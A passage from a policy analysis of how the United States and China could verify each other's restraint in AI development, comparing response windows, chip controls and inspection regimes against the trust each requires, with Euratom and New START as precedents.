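These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, and they change a great deal under other reasonable assumptions about monitoring cost and payoffs. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months and cooperation couldn't start at the original monitoring cost. If both countries did the same safety research and verified it, cooperation could last until month 25.5.

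The model also covers only each power's restraint of its own AI program, not its policing of allies or of companies abroad. The dates therefore don't carry over to a secret project in Japan or Malaysia. Such a project might start further behind, and the power responsible for it might gain less from its success. The usual response in the model, resuming one's own research, might not frighten a Malaysian data center owner at all.

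The effect of delay carries over to divided enforcement, because Beijing would have to wait for Washington to answer each notice and perhaps to persuade an ally. Any weeks in which Beijing held back its own researchers while it waited would count against the response window. Two months of holding them back would bring Gan's date forward from month 18.9 to month 10.9. A deadline for answering notices that seemed reasonable in the first year might therefore be too long in the second.

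Restricting the supply of chips is another way to gain time. Gan treats the growth of compute as given, and finds that the date falls to month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six. Slower growth should make the date later. If the two powers restricted new chips in their spheres, they would give each other longer to notice a breach without needing extra access to each other's data centers.

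### How much access each check requires

Divided enforcement reduces how much the two governments need to trust each other, but a check that exposes secrets reverses some of that reduction. In the earlier illustration of trust, a government needed a 50 percent chance of its partner's good behavior if it would soon notice light policing, and 67 percent if it wouldn't. An outside check could bring the threshold back down to 50 percent by removing the extra loss of 7. If the check let a bad partner learn secrets worth 3, the threshold would be 59 percent. If the secrets were worth 7, it would be 67 percent again, and the check wouldn't reduce the trust needed at all.

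The table is a judgment of how the main checks compare.

| Check | Access required | Saving in trust it uses up |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and published models | None | None |
| Register of coded chip numbers | Company records, in coded form | A little |
| Audit of the regulator | Budgets, staff and some case files, for neutral auditors | Some |
| Random rechecks, as with Euratom | Case files and some data centers, for neutral inspectors | A good deal |
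| Inspection by the other power, as in Plan A | Most large data centers, for the rival's officials | Nearly all |

Neutral inspectors would reveal less to a rival than the rival's own inspectors would, but only if they kept what they learned to themselves. To guard against leaks, Euratom's members could object to particular IAEA inspectors, and Euratom could ask the agency to study its most sensitive plant designs on Euratom's premises without taking copies. An AI agreement could use the same rules for source code and the names of informants. But the inspectors would still understand what they had seen, and both governments would have good reason to recruit them as spies.

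Access can also end suddenly. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons, but it became harder for either to confirm that the other was doing so. Both could still watch by satellite without the other's permission. Beijing and Washington would be unwise to rely on a check that a dispute over Taiwan could end, unless they could still see enough from a distance to know when to worry.

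How much the United States and China could see of each other's policing depends largely on the limit they set on training compute. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours, or a month on 100,000 chips, so satellites and chip records might be enough for much of the checking. The lower limit proposed by MIRI would require inspectors in many ordinary data centers.
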